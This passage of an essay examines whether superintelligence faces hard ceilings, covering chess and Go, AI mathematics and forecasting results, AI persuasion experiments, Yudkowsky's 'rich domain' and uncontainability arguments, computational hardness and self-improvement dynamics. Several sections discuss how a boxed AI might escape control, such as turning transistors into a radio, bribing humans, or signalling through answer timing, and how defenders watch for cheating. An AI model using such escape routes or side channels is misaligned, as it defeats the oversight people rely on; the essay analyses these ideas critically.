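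Chess supports Narayanan and Kapoor less than this suggests, because a superhuman player can have familiar ideas and still win almost every time. Humans had found most of the right ideas but still got far worse results than AlphaZero. The essay's author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games against all the world's grandmasters, conferring over one move a day, before they won a single game.

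The economist Matt Clancy replied that chess may be too constrained for radically new ideas, and suggested comparing it with Go because Go has far more possible strategies. If AI found more that humans had missed in Go than in chess, that would suggest superintelligence becomes more powerful as its options multiply. The evidence from Go fits this idea fairly well. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues graded millions of moves that professionals had played since 1950. The quality of play rose markedly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and players began to try more new moves.

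Another commenter suggested extending the comparison from tic-tac-toe through chess to Go and on to richer domains. If the trend held, there would be more room to surpass human ability in the real world than in any game, the reverse of Hoel's view that intelligence matters less as games become more complex. But the trend may not continue outside games, because a Go program can play millions of practice games that each end with a clear result, and few real tasks offer so much feedback.

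### Mathematics

AI has recently improved fastest in mathematics. Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems for the research organisation Epoch AI, and the hardest set, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and that Epoch considered the tier saturated.

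The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections cannot explain most of the rise, because a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent on the original Tier 4 set even if 42 per cent of its problems had been impossible to answer correctly.

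The early score of 5 per cent was therefore far below any ceiling. The new score is close to the test's maximum of 100 per cent, but that maximum is not a limit on how far mathematics can go. The result probably shows that ability can exceed any single mathematician's, since the problems come from many specialities. It is weaker evidence that ability can exceed that of mathematicians as a group, who wrote the problems and knew the answers.

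Unsolved problems are a better test. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, notes that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. Each solution goes beyond what humans had achieved, though people might have found it with more time.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

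The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, where they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

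| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI in the main analysis. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

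The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and across the groups this number correlated closely with how much opinions changed. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

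These results show that it is possible to outperform the best humans tested, at least in text conversations between strangers. They also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that superhuman speed is irrelevant to most tasks, because speed mattered in this setting and people cannot write 300 good words in a second.

The tie at human speed could mean that nobody can make a 50-word message much more persuasive than a champion debater does, or that current models are no better than debaters at choosing their words. Adding more claims also seems to bring diminishing returns. An increase from 12 claims to 37 accompanied a gain of about four points. If each further tripling added the same amount, the next four points would take more than 100 claims, and readers have limited time and patience.

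When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. One conversation therefore gives little lasting control over what people think, though repeated conversations might give more.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their predictions about persuasion and forecasting among those that events have refuted or soon will. This overstates the evidence on persuasion, because nobody in these experiments had to act seriously against their own interests. Participants lost nothing by changing an opinion, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is close to the kind of test that Narayanan and Kapoor had already called insufficient.

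### Forecasting

Forecasting is the clearest test of their claim, because chance sets a limit that can be written down. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. If an event has probability p on the available evidence and a forecaster says q, the average score is

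p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster with the same evidence can remove it. The second is the forecaster's own error. For events with a true probability of 80 per cent, a perfect forecaster averages 0.16, only 0.01 better than one who always says 70 per cent.

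Better evidence can help more. If a researcher discovers that half of these events have a probability of 95 per cent and the other half 65 per cent, forecasting those numbers gives an average score of about 0.14. That improvement is more than twice as large as the one from removing the forecaster's error. How close humans are to the ceiling therefore depends on how much useful evidence they leave unread, and AI systems can read far more than people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes how Preseen's system read election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters to forecast the Pope's travel.

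AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. In February Metaculus (2026), a platform where people predict public events, reported that humans were still ahead and projected that AI would not overtake its professional forecasters until mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, concluded that the best AI systems had matched superforecasters. On 5 September a system became the first AI to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times.

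However, tournament rankings reward diligence as well as accuracy. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results of some simpler bots in earlier cups. In spring 2026 one bot came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but also 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Everyone who beat it was therefore in this more active group, and most of the group beat it. An AI doesn't tire of answering questions, so some of its success may come from persistence. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author has an interest in AI forecasting, likewise compares these results to exhibition matches.

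The claim of parity on ForecastBench has its own weakness, because many of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that when the organisers showed one model the market prices, its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. Good Judgment has a stake in the question because it sells human superforecasters' forecasts, but the correlation still needs an explanation. A system that mostly copies the market will look as good as the market even if it can't forecast by itself.

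*The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 market forecasts on ForecastBench, compared 527 entries with the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better. This could be because the ceiling is low and markets already use nearly all the available evidence, or because the systems rely on the price and are not yet good enough to improve on it.

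Consistent profits would be evidence that there is room for better forecasts, because a trader can beat a market reliably only by knowing something that the price does not reflect. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, but with so many traders, a few are bound to be very lucky. Another AI forecasting company, FutureSearch, had made 6 per cent on $100,000 since June, which could easily be chance.

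The forecasting results so far don't show whether the best human forecasters are near the limit of what is possible. Scott Alexander explains in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* why the next year or two should be more informative. An improving AI will match the best humans at some point wherever the limit lies. Its scores should level off soon afterwards if those humans are near the limit, and keep pulling ahead of theirs if they aren't. Questions with no market price to copy would provide a clearer test.

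Even a plateau would apply only to the kind of question tested. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that about a year earlier AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions matter more to anyone choosing between actions.

A plateau in forecasting would also be weak evidence of limits on other tasks. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI will become wildly superhuman at most things but not at forecasting. It compares treating a low ceiling there as evidence against superintelligence to pointing out that no AI will ever be much better than people at Candy Land, a children's board game in which players make no choices.

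## The view that the real contest is not confined to the rules

A proof about a game covers only the moves that the rules allow, but players in a real game can do much more. Even in Candy Land, a player could stack the deck before the game. Eliezer Yudkowsky built a general objection on possibilities like this in the mid-2010s, in pages for Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas.

### Games on paper and games in a room

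Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some things a player could do in a real game of chess. The player could choose a move likely to fool this particular opponent, which is ordinary chess, but could also annoy, bribe or drug the opponent, pay the referees, or swap pieces while nobody is looking. The last item is to find an entirely different way to get whatever the player wanted from winning.

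The same applies to tic-tac-toe. "Logical" tic-tac-toe consists only of the marks on the grid, and anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against any opponent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* acknowledges this, but describes a hypothetical machine that makes its own transistors work as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player. The radio is the more plausible part, since a circuit that researchers evolved with a computer algorithm once turned out to work as a radio receiver.

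Yudkowsky's term for settings like the room is a rich domain. A domain is rich, relative to a given intelligence, if it meets two conditions:

- It has too many strategies, with too little regularity among them, for that intelligence to search for all the best ones.
- Its known workings do not give that intelligence an easy way to prove that some event can't happen or that some goal is out of reach.

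Logical tic-tac-toe meets neither condition for an adult. Logical chess meets the first, but whether it meets the second depends on the goal. For example, the rules make a win in one move impossible, but nobody can prove that White has no forced win in 60 moves.

One ranking of domains, based on judgment rather than measurement, goes from narrowest to richest: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet, the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go, even though Go has more than 10^170 positions and tic-tac-toe only a few thousand, because no rulebook describes everything that people in a room can do.

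Physical connections don't always give an agent more options. The gravity of a 100-gram pebble on Earth accelerates the Moon by only about 5 × 10^−29 metres per second squared. Arbital gives a thrown pebble as an example of an influence that an AI probably couldn't use.

Engineers can also try to make a domain narrow on purpose. For example, they could build a machine that can only write proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A simple program would check each proof and report whether it is valid, and nobody would read the proof. The machine could then send only two messages, and people could think through the consequences of both. If it could send 20 characters, using 26 letters and a space, it would have 27^20, or about 4 × 10^28, possible messages. Even the yes-or-no version needs care, because the machine could also send information through the timing of its answer. If people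 can tell 1,000 arrival times apart, the answer can carry 2,000 possible messages.

Arbital uses this theorem prover to make "almost all" precise. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't work out in advance everything it might do. According to Arbital, any superintelligence with more complicated options than the theorem prover has at least a 1/3 chance of being uncontainable. This claim is fairly modest, since it leaves up to a 2/3 chance that people could foresee the agent's options. But the theorem prover also shows how much less useful a system can become when its domain is narrow. It could settle whether a known conjecture has a proof, but letting it suggest new theorems would again give it a rich set of messages.

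### Strategies that people would not recognise

When people can't predict an agent, it is usually because the agent is better than they are at the task. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play chess at least as well by making those moves. But an agent can also surprise people without being more capable, if it searches among options that humans find hard to consider. According to Arbital, most anecdotes about programs doing surprising things fit this description.

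In these cases, people might still understand the strategy once they saw it. Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win with options that people didn't imagine, couldn't invent and wouldn't understand even after a glimpse of them. Its example is someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. This person might think of running river water over some of the surfaces, and would understand the idea if somebody else suggested it. But they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner, which compresses a gas to heat it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, cooling it enough to absorb heat from the house. Without knowing how pressure affects temperature, they couldn't tell that the machine would work.

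The 11th-century builder could have correctly said that river water can't cool a house below the temperature of the river. Air conditioners can make the house colder without violating this limit, because they don't use river water. The builder would have been wrong only to conclude that nobody could ever make the house colder.

The example is less useful for judging how much intelligence alone could achieve. People today have much the same brains as people in the 11th century, and they know about air conditioners because many researchers did experiments over several centuries. A strategy based on better knowledge can thus be unrecognisable even to someone equally intelligent, but a superintelligence would also have to get that knowledge from somewhere.

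Yudkowsky has claimed that a superintelligence might need very little evidence. In 2008 he wrote that one watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though he did not claim that it would already prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quoted the passage as an example of overstating what even infinite intelligence could do.

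A superintelligence that saw three webcam frames of a falling apple might think of general relativity, but it couldn't confirm the theory from the video. The frames give three positions of the apple, and constant acceleration, as in Newton's theory, can fit any three positions exactly. Near the ground, the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is far too small to see in a picture about a thousand pixels high. Anyone who wanted to build a device that relies on the difference would need better measurements.

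### Rewriting the no-win test

*Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* compares conquering the world to the Kobayashi Maru test, which first appeared in the 1982 film *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan*. A cadet commands a simulated starship and receives a distress call from a civilian ship in neutral territory. If the cadet attempts a rescue, an overwhelming enemy force attacks, and if the cadet does not, the civilians are lost. James T. Kirk fails twice, then secretly reprograms the simulation so the rescue can succeed.

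The designers made sure that no order from the bridge leads to a rescue. Kirk rewrote the program rather than finding an order that worked. He could do this because the simulation ran on a computer he could reach, and because he had the skill to change the program and an opportunity to do it unnoticed. A captain facing the same enemy in a real battle would have no program to rewrite.

If the objection succeeds, the fact that no player can do something in the game does not show that no agent can do it in the world. But the objection does not show that some agent can do it, because the goal may still be out of reach for other reasons.

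Conti and Caroland, in *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru*, describe a version of the test that they gave to 20 students on a government course in cyber warfare. With little warning, the students had to write down the first 100 digits of pi from memory. The instructors told them to cheat but said that anyone caught would fail, and they caught nobody. One student made a false cover for a textbook, with the digits in matching type. Another noticed that the instructors never handed out exam paper, and turned in a sheet he had written beforehand. A third memorised ten digits and made up the rest, correctly guessing that nobody would check them all.

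The students found many weaknesses that their instructors had overlooked, though the instructors admit that they didn't try very hard to catch anyone. The students' permission to cheat also mattered. Conti and Caroland considered leaving them to cheat on their own initiative, but believed that most, if not all, would then have failed the exam instead of cheating. Likewise, an agent that could break the rules might not want to, or might never look for a way.

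### Three kinds of novelty

People who say that a superintelligence would "find another way" can mean several things, and these would remove different limits. The superintelligence might make a move that nobody listed, such as bribing the referee. It might find an unknown consequence of known laws of nature, or it might use a law that nobody has discovered.

A move that the rules don't list is often easy to understand afterwards. It can defeat a limit that holds only because people expect everyone to follow the rules, and Kirk and the students succeeded this way.

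The unknown consequences of known rules can be much harder to recognise. Chess players know all the rules, yet nobody knows whether perfect play leads to a draw. Similarly, physicists had known quantum mechanics for about 60 years when, in 1986, two researchers found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than many theorists had thought possible. A discovery like this can disprove a supposed limit that rests on failed attempts or a simplified theory, but it can't overturn the physical laws that make the discovery possible.

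If a limit follows correctly from the known laws of nature, only an undiscovered law could lift it. Nineteenth-century chemists had good evidence that nobody could turn lead into gold. Chemical reactions still can't do it, however intelligent the chemist, because they rearrange electrons and leave the atomic nucleus alone. But particle accelerators can change the nucleus, which those chemists knew nothing about, and physicists have used them to make tiny amounts of gold from lead.

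| What the limit rests on | Example | What could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that people enforce | A cadet may only give orders from the bridge | An unlisted move |
| The lack of a known method | Nobody can cure a certain disease | An unknown consequence of known laws |
| A known physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | An undiscovered law |
| A mathematical proof | Nobody can force a win at logical tic-tac-toe | Nothing, as long as the proof's conditions hold |

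How much weight to give undiscovered laws is a matter of judgment. Earlier generations were missing important physics, and the present one has probably not found everything. But experiments have tested the known laws very precisely under ordinary conditions. The apparent absence of other civilisations is also weak evidence against some undiscovered laws. If travel faster than light were possible, visitors could have reached Earth from much farther away, so their apparent absence would be harder to explain. The evidence is weak because intelligent life may be very rare.

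### Whether anyone could test the objection

A believer can reply "it finds another way" to any proposed limit, which makes the objection look unfalsifiable. If an AI fails to escape from a locked-down computer, the believer can say that a smarter one would have. If nobody can think of a way out, the believer can say that this is to be expected when the agent is smarter than everyone.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge against Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work endangers the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. They are disputing a different claim, that training will give AIs goals very unlike human ones, but one of their examples applies here too. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to work might be plotting to poison everyone, but that possibility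 alone is no reason to believe it. Likewise, an undiscovered escape route is possible in almost any setting, but that alone doesn't make it likely. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* also argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on thought experiments and unexamined premises.

Tests can provide some evidence about whether there is a way out. Suppose that people think there is a 50 per cent chance that a locked-down computer has a weakness, and that each expert tester would find an existing weakness 30 per cent of the time. If ten testers work independently and find nothing, the chance of a weakness falls to

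0.5 × 0.7^10 / (0.5 × 0.7^10 + 0.5) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 per cent. But this works only for weaknesses that the testers could find. If a weakness depends on physics that none of them knows, they would fail whether or not it exists, and the chance stays at 50 per cent. The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore much fairer against appeals to strong uncontainability than against the claim that people overlook bribes and software bugs.

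In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If it would do something terrible, he argues, its designers should treat that as a bug even if they are sure it will never have such power. This argument doesn't depend on predicting that the AI will escape. He compares the situation to NASA discovering that a rocket's engines will explode if four planets line up. NASA's engineers would fix the program even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years.

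This is a sensible rule for people who design AI systems, because they often can't prove that a limit will hold. But a reason to be careful is not evidence that the agent could escape. Yudkowsky himself recommends secondary precautions that assume the agent might be unable to escape, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. He says such measures should work if the agent has realistic power and can't break the laws of physics as people understand them.

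### Whether a changed game counts as a win

A player who swaps pieces hasn't won at chess, since a win means checkmate by legal moves. If the agent wants that kind of win, cheating can't get around the proof that White has no win in one move. In the original Star Trek story, Kirk receives a commendation for his solution to the Kobayashi Maru test, but in the 2009 film the academy reprimands him for violating the spirit of the test. According to The A.V. Club's *The true ethical lessons of the Kobayashi Maru test in Star Trek*, Janet Stemwedel argued in Forbes that his trick showed creative thinking but kept him from learning to lose, which the test was meant to teach.

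Whether this answers the objection depends on what the agent wants. A player who wants the prize money can get it by fooling the referee. A researcher who wants to know whether a theorem is true can't find out by bribing the person who checks the proof, and a patient can't recover by altering a laboratory report. Money, control and survival resemble the prize, because an agent can get them without following any particular set of rules. The difference between winning the game and changing it therefore matters least for the goals that people worry about most.

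### The rules of the wider world

An agent that leaves one set of rules still has to obey physical law, and limits return at that level. Air conditioners are an example, because they avoid the limit on river water but have a limit of their own. A machine that removes heat from a room at absolute temperature T_c and releases it outdoors at T_h can remove at most

T_c / (T_h − T_c)

units of heat for each unit of work. With 295 kelvin indoors and 308 kelvin outdoors, that is 295/13, or about 23 units. An ordinary air conditioner removes three or four. There is still plenty of room for improvement, but no design that works between those temperatures can remove 24.

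The world also contains shortages, delays and opponents. An agent that wants to bribe a referee needs money, and the referee must be willing to take it. A model of chess that included these obstacles would describe a real match better, but nobody could use it to calculate the best possible result. An agent that acts outside the rules therefore still faces limits, but they may be much higher than the limit people can prove for the game itself, and they are usually unknown.

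### Defenders can change the rules too

An opponent who notices that pieces have moved can start watching the board. The table shows a simple version of this contest. The agent either plays normally or swaps pieces, and the opponent either concentrates on the game or watches for swaps. Normal play leads to a draw if the opponent concentrates, but an opponent who is watching for swaps is distracted and loses some games. If the opponent sees a swap, the referees count the game as a loss for the agent. The entries are the agent's average results, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

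| Agent's choice | Opponent concentrates | Opponent watches |
|---|---|---|
| Play normally | 0 | +1/5 |
| Swap pieces | +1 | −1 |

If the opponent never watches, the agent swaps every time and always wins. The opponent does best to watch at random in 5 games out of 11. The agent then averages 1/11 whether it doesn't swap, which gives (5/11)(1/5) = 1/11, or does, which gives 6/11 − 5/11 = 1/11. By swapping at random in 1 game out of 11, the agent can secure the same average against any opponent. The chance to cheat therefore helps the agent even when the opponent responds perfectly, because the opponent has to divert attention to preventing it. But it helps far less than it would against an opponent who never watches.

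A forum user called GoteNoSente points out that prisoners and prison staff play a real version of this contest every day, and that the prisoners almost always lose. A prison is a rich domain, since prisoners can bribe, trick and dig. But prisoners aren't generally more intelligent than their guards, and the guards have seen most of their tricks before, so this is weak evidence about a superintelligence. It does show that many options aren't enough when experienced people are watching for them.

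Defenders can't watch for a trick that nobody has thought of, but they can sometimes block a whole class of tricks at once. If the players sit in separate rooms and the referees make all the moves on the board, neither player can swap pieces by any sleight of hand, though either could still bribe the referees.

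## Whether hard computational problems hold back a more capable agent

An agent that finds a way around the rules of a game may still have to calculate something, such as the shortest delivery route, the shape of a protein or the key to a coded message. The time some calculations take grows so quickly with their size that no computer can finish the larger ones. Some people therefore expect this limit to hold back a superintelligence much as it holds back humans.

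### Complexity classes

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input, written n. For a delivery route, n could be the number of towns to visit. Computer scientists sort problems with a yes-or-no answer into classes:

- P contains the problems that some method always solves in at most about n^k steps, where k is a fixed number. An example is whether a road map has a route of under 100 kilometres between two towns.
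- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in at most about n^k steps. An example is whether a van can visit every town on a list and return home within 1,000 kilometres. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed tour, but finding a short enough one may take far longer.
- NP-complete problems, including the van's tour, are the hardest in NP. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, because computer scientists know how to translate all the others into it.
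- EXPTIME contains the problems that some method solves in at most about 2^(n^k) steps. It includes all of P and NP.

A problem is hard if the running time of every known general method for solving it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the input. NP-complete problems are hard in this sense, but nobody has proved that they have no fast method. Nearly all experts believe they have none, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP that Hoel cites. A theorem from the 1960s does rule out a fast method for the EXPTIME-complete problems, the hardest in the class EXPTIME.

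A proof of P ≠ NP may now be closer. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a similar conjecture about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers had seen VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), three separate checking programs confirmed Anthropic's proof, but there was no public record of a full review by human mathematicians.

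### Chess on boards of any size

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position, with no limit on the number of moves.

Their proof first shows that the problem is in EXPTIME. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(n²) arrangements, and a computer can work backwards through all of them as the makers of endgame tables do. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein then took a logical game already known to be EXPTIME-complete and showed how to turn any position in it into a chess position with the same winner. A fast method for chess would therefore also solve the logical game quickly, which is impossible.

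This doesn't show how hard ordinary chess is, because a growth rate doesn't determine how many steps a method takes at a particular size. For example, a method that takes 2^n steps grows exponentially but needs only 256 steps at n = 8. A method that takes 10^50 × n steps grows only linearly, but at the same size it needs 8 × 10^50 steps, too many to finish in practice.

The theorem also covers every position, including crowded ones that never come up in normal play. The starting position could be much easier to solve. In Hex, for example, the first player is known to win from the empty board, but nobody knows a fast way to tell who is winning in the middle of a game. Solving ordinary chess seems to take a lot of computation because known methods would have to search an enormous number of positions.

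### Naam's argument about self-improvement

An AI that can design a smarter AI might start a runaway process in which each generation improves on the last by more or in less time. The science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that such a process is very unlikely because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size. His main example is chemistry. Computing exactly how a molecule behaves is impractical beyond a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take about N² steps for a molecule of size N.

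Naam then supposes that designing an AI of intelligence N also takes work proportional to N². An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19 per cent, and all the gains together would only double the first AI's intelligence.

This example assumes that every generation has the same amount of time and starts from nothing. The human team has an intelligence of 1 and does 4 units of work in that time, enough to design an AI of intelligence 2. That AI does 8 units, enough to reach √8 ≈ 2.83. The next does 11.3 units and reaches 3.36. Progress stops at 4, because an AI of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work, just enough to design its equal.

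But engineers rarely start from nothing. If each AI builds on its predecessor's design, the work required is only the difference between the old N² and the new one. Intelligence then goes from 2 to 3.46, 5.08 and 6.80, and keeps rising by nearly 2 per generation. It no longer has an upper limit, but there is still no runaway growth.

The same calculation works for other costs. If reaching intelligence N costs N^p in total, and an AI's rate of work is proportional to its intelligence, then

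dN/dt = c · N^(2 − p)

for some constant c. When p = 2, as Naam supposes, intelligence rises at a steady rate. When p = 1 it grows exponentially, and when p is below 1 it would become infinite in a finite time. Naam is therefore right that a squared cost prevents a runaway, provided that the amount of hardware and the efficiency of the software stay the same.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes models in which AI also reduces the computing power it needs, so the same hardware does more research. In these models the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. Here λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Runaway growth is possible whenever λ is greater than β, even if both show diminishing returns. However, each generation of AI takes time to build and test, and progress can't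 become infinitely fast unless that time shrinks towards zero.

Whether real AI research meets these conditions has to be measured. Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, later studied Anthropic's internal data. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the change to AI and saw no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. A single doubling of speed doesn't show whether progress will run away, because a runaway would require the speed to keep rising.

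### Adams's argument that hard problems box in every solver

Keith Adams (2026) makes a broader claim in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He expects hard problems to constrain a superintelligence on all sides, as they do people, because such problems are common in ordinary life. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, objects that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because it has no technical definition. Hardness has one, and a proof that a problem is hard covers every possible method of solving it.

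Adams also suggests building obstacles for AI out of hard problems. Cryptographers already protect messages this way, by forcing an attacker without the key to solve a hard problem to read them. Adams admits he has no worked-out method for applying this to AI safety.

Arithmetic supports this view. Suppose a computer can solve problems up to size 60, and its owner replaces it with one a million times faster.

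| Number of steps for size n | Largest size before | Largest size after |
|---|---|---|
| n | 60 | 60,000,000 |
| n² | 60 | 60,000 |
| n³ | 60 | 6,000 |
| 2^n | 60 | 80 |

If the number of steps needed to solve a problem doubles with each unit of size, a million times more computing power raises the largest solvable size by only about 20 units, because 2^20 is roughly a million. Better methods can help more than better hardware. Finding the shortest tour of 20 towns by comparing every possibility means checking about 6 × 10^16 tours, but a method from 1962 needs only about 4 × 10^8 steps, because it stores the best way of covering each group of towns. Even with this method, the number of steps more than doubles with each extra town.

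### What 20 more units are worth

Whether 20 units matter depends on their use. A strong chess engine has to do very roughly twice as much work to look one move further ahead, counting each side's moves separately. With a million times more computing power, it could therefore see about 20 moves further, ten by each side. That would be an enormous advantage in a game between humans.

Against another engine, the advantage of more computing depends on how much room is left for improvement. An old rule of thumb among chess programmers is that each doubling of computing gains 50 to 70 Elo points. Today's best engines gain perhaps only 10 to 20 points in slow games from the normal starting position, because nearly all these games are drawn. The table shows an engine's expected score against a copy of itself with less computing, assuming a constant gain per doubling.

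| Elo points per doubling | Score with 10 times the computing | Score with a million times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 76% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 57% | 85% |

The real scores would probably be lower, especially in the last column, since the gain per doubling shrinks as play approaches perfection. The computation needed to look further ahead grows at the same rate in both rows, but the rows differ in how often the opponent makes mistakes that a deeper search can exploit.

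### Gwern's reply

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern argues that the step from hard problems to weak AIs relies on several unstated premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are hard problems.
2. Agents can solve hard problems only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
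5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together also make little difference.

Gwern considers each of the first five questionable or false. The problem with the first two is that complexity classes usually describe how much computation it takes to solve every case exactly, including the worst one, and many real cases are much easier. Gwern cites a program that found a plan for a set of satellites by solving a logical problem with almost 20 million true-or-false variables. The search took 14.5 seconds, though there were up to 2^20,000,000 combinations to check by brute force.

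An answer also doesn't have to be perfect. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. If the shortest tour were 10,000 kilometres long, theirs would be less than 5 kilometres longer. The largest problem of this kind that anyone had solved exactly had 85,900 cities, and the number of possible tours of those cities has more than 386,000 digits.

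Sometimes people can avoid the hard problem altogether. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way by sight, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor. *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly argues that even if no fast method solves every case of a problem, someone may be able to solve a particular case by noticing a regularity in it. A commenter on the post points out that engineers design modern computer chips even though trying every arrangement would be hopeless.

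Gwern disputes the third premise by pointing out that complexity classes ignore constant factors. A method that takes 1,000 × n² steps and one that takes n² have the same growth rate, but the second is 1,000 times faster. The growth rate alone therefore doesn't show how much more capable one agent is than another. An agent can also acquire more hardware, while Naam assumes in his calculation that every generation has the same amount.

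A recent claimed result shows that an algorithm with a slower growth rate may save no time in practice. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logical problems must grow exponentially with their size. If the proof is right, the time grows more slowly, though still faster than any polynomial, so the proof would not settle whether P = NP. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that a proof-checking program had accepted the result but that independent experts had yet to review it. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new method still tries all the combinations on every problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could hold a problem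 large enough to benefit.

### Small advantages and large rewards

The fourth premise fails wherever a small advantage decides who wins. A runner can win a race by a hundredth of a second. A delivery company whose profit is a few per cent of its revenue would gain a great deal by cutting its costs by 1 or 2 per cent.

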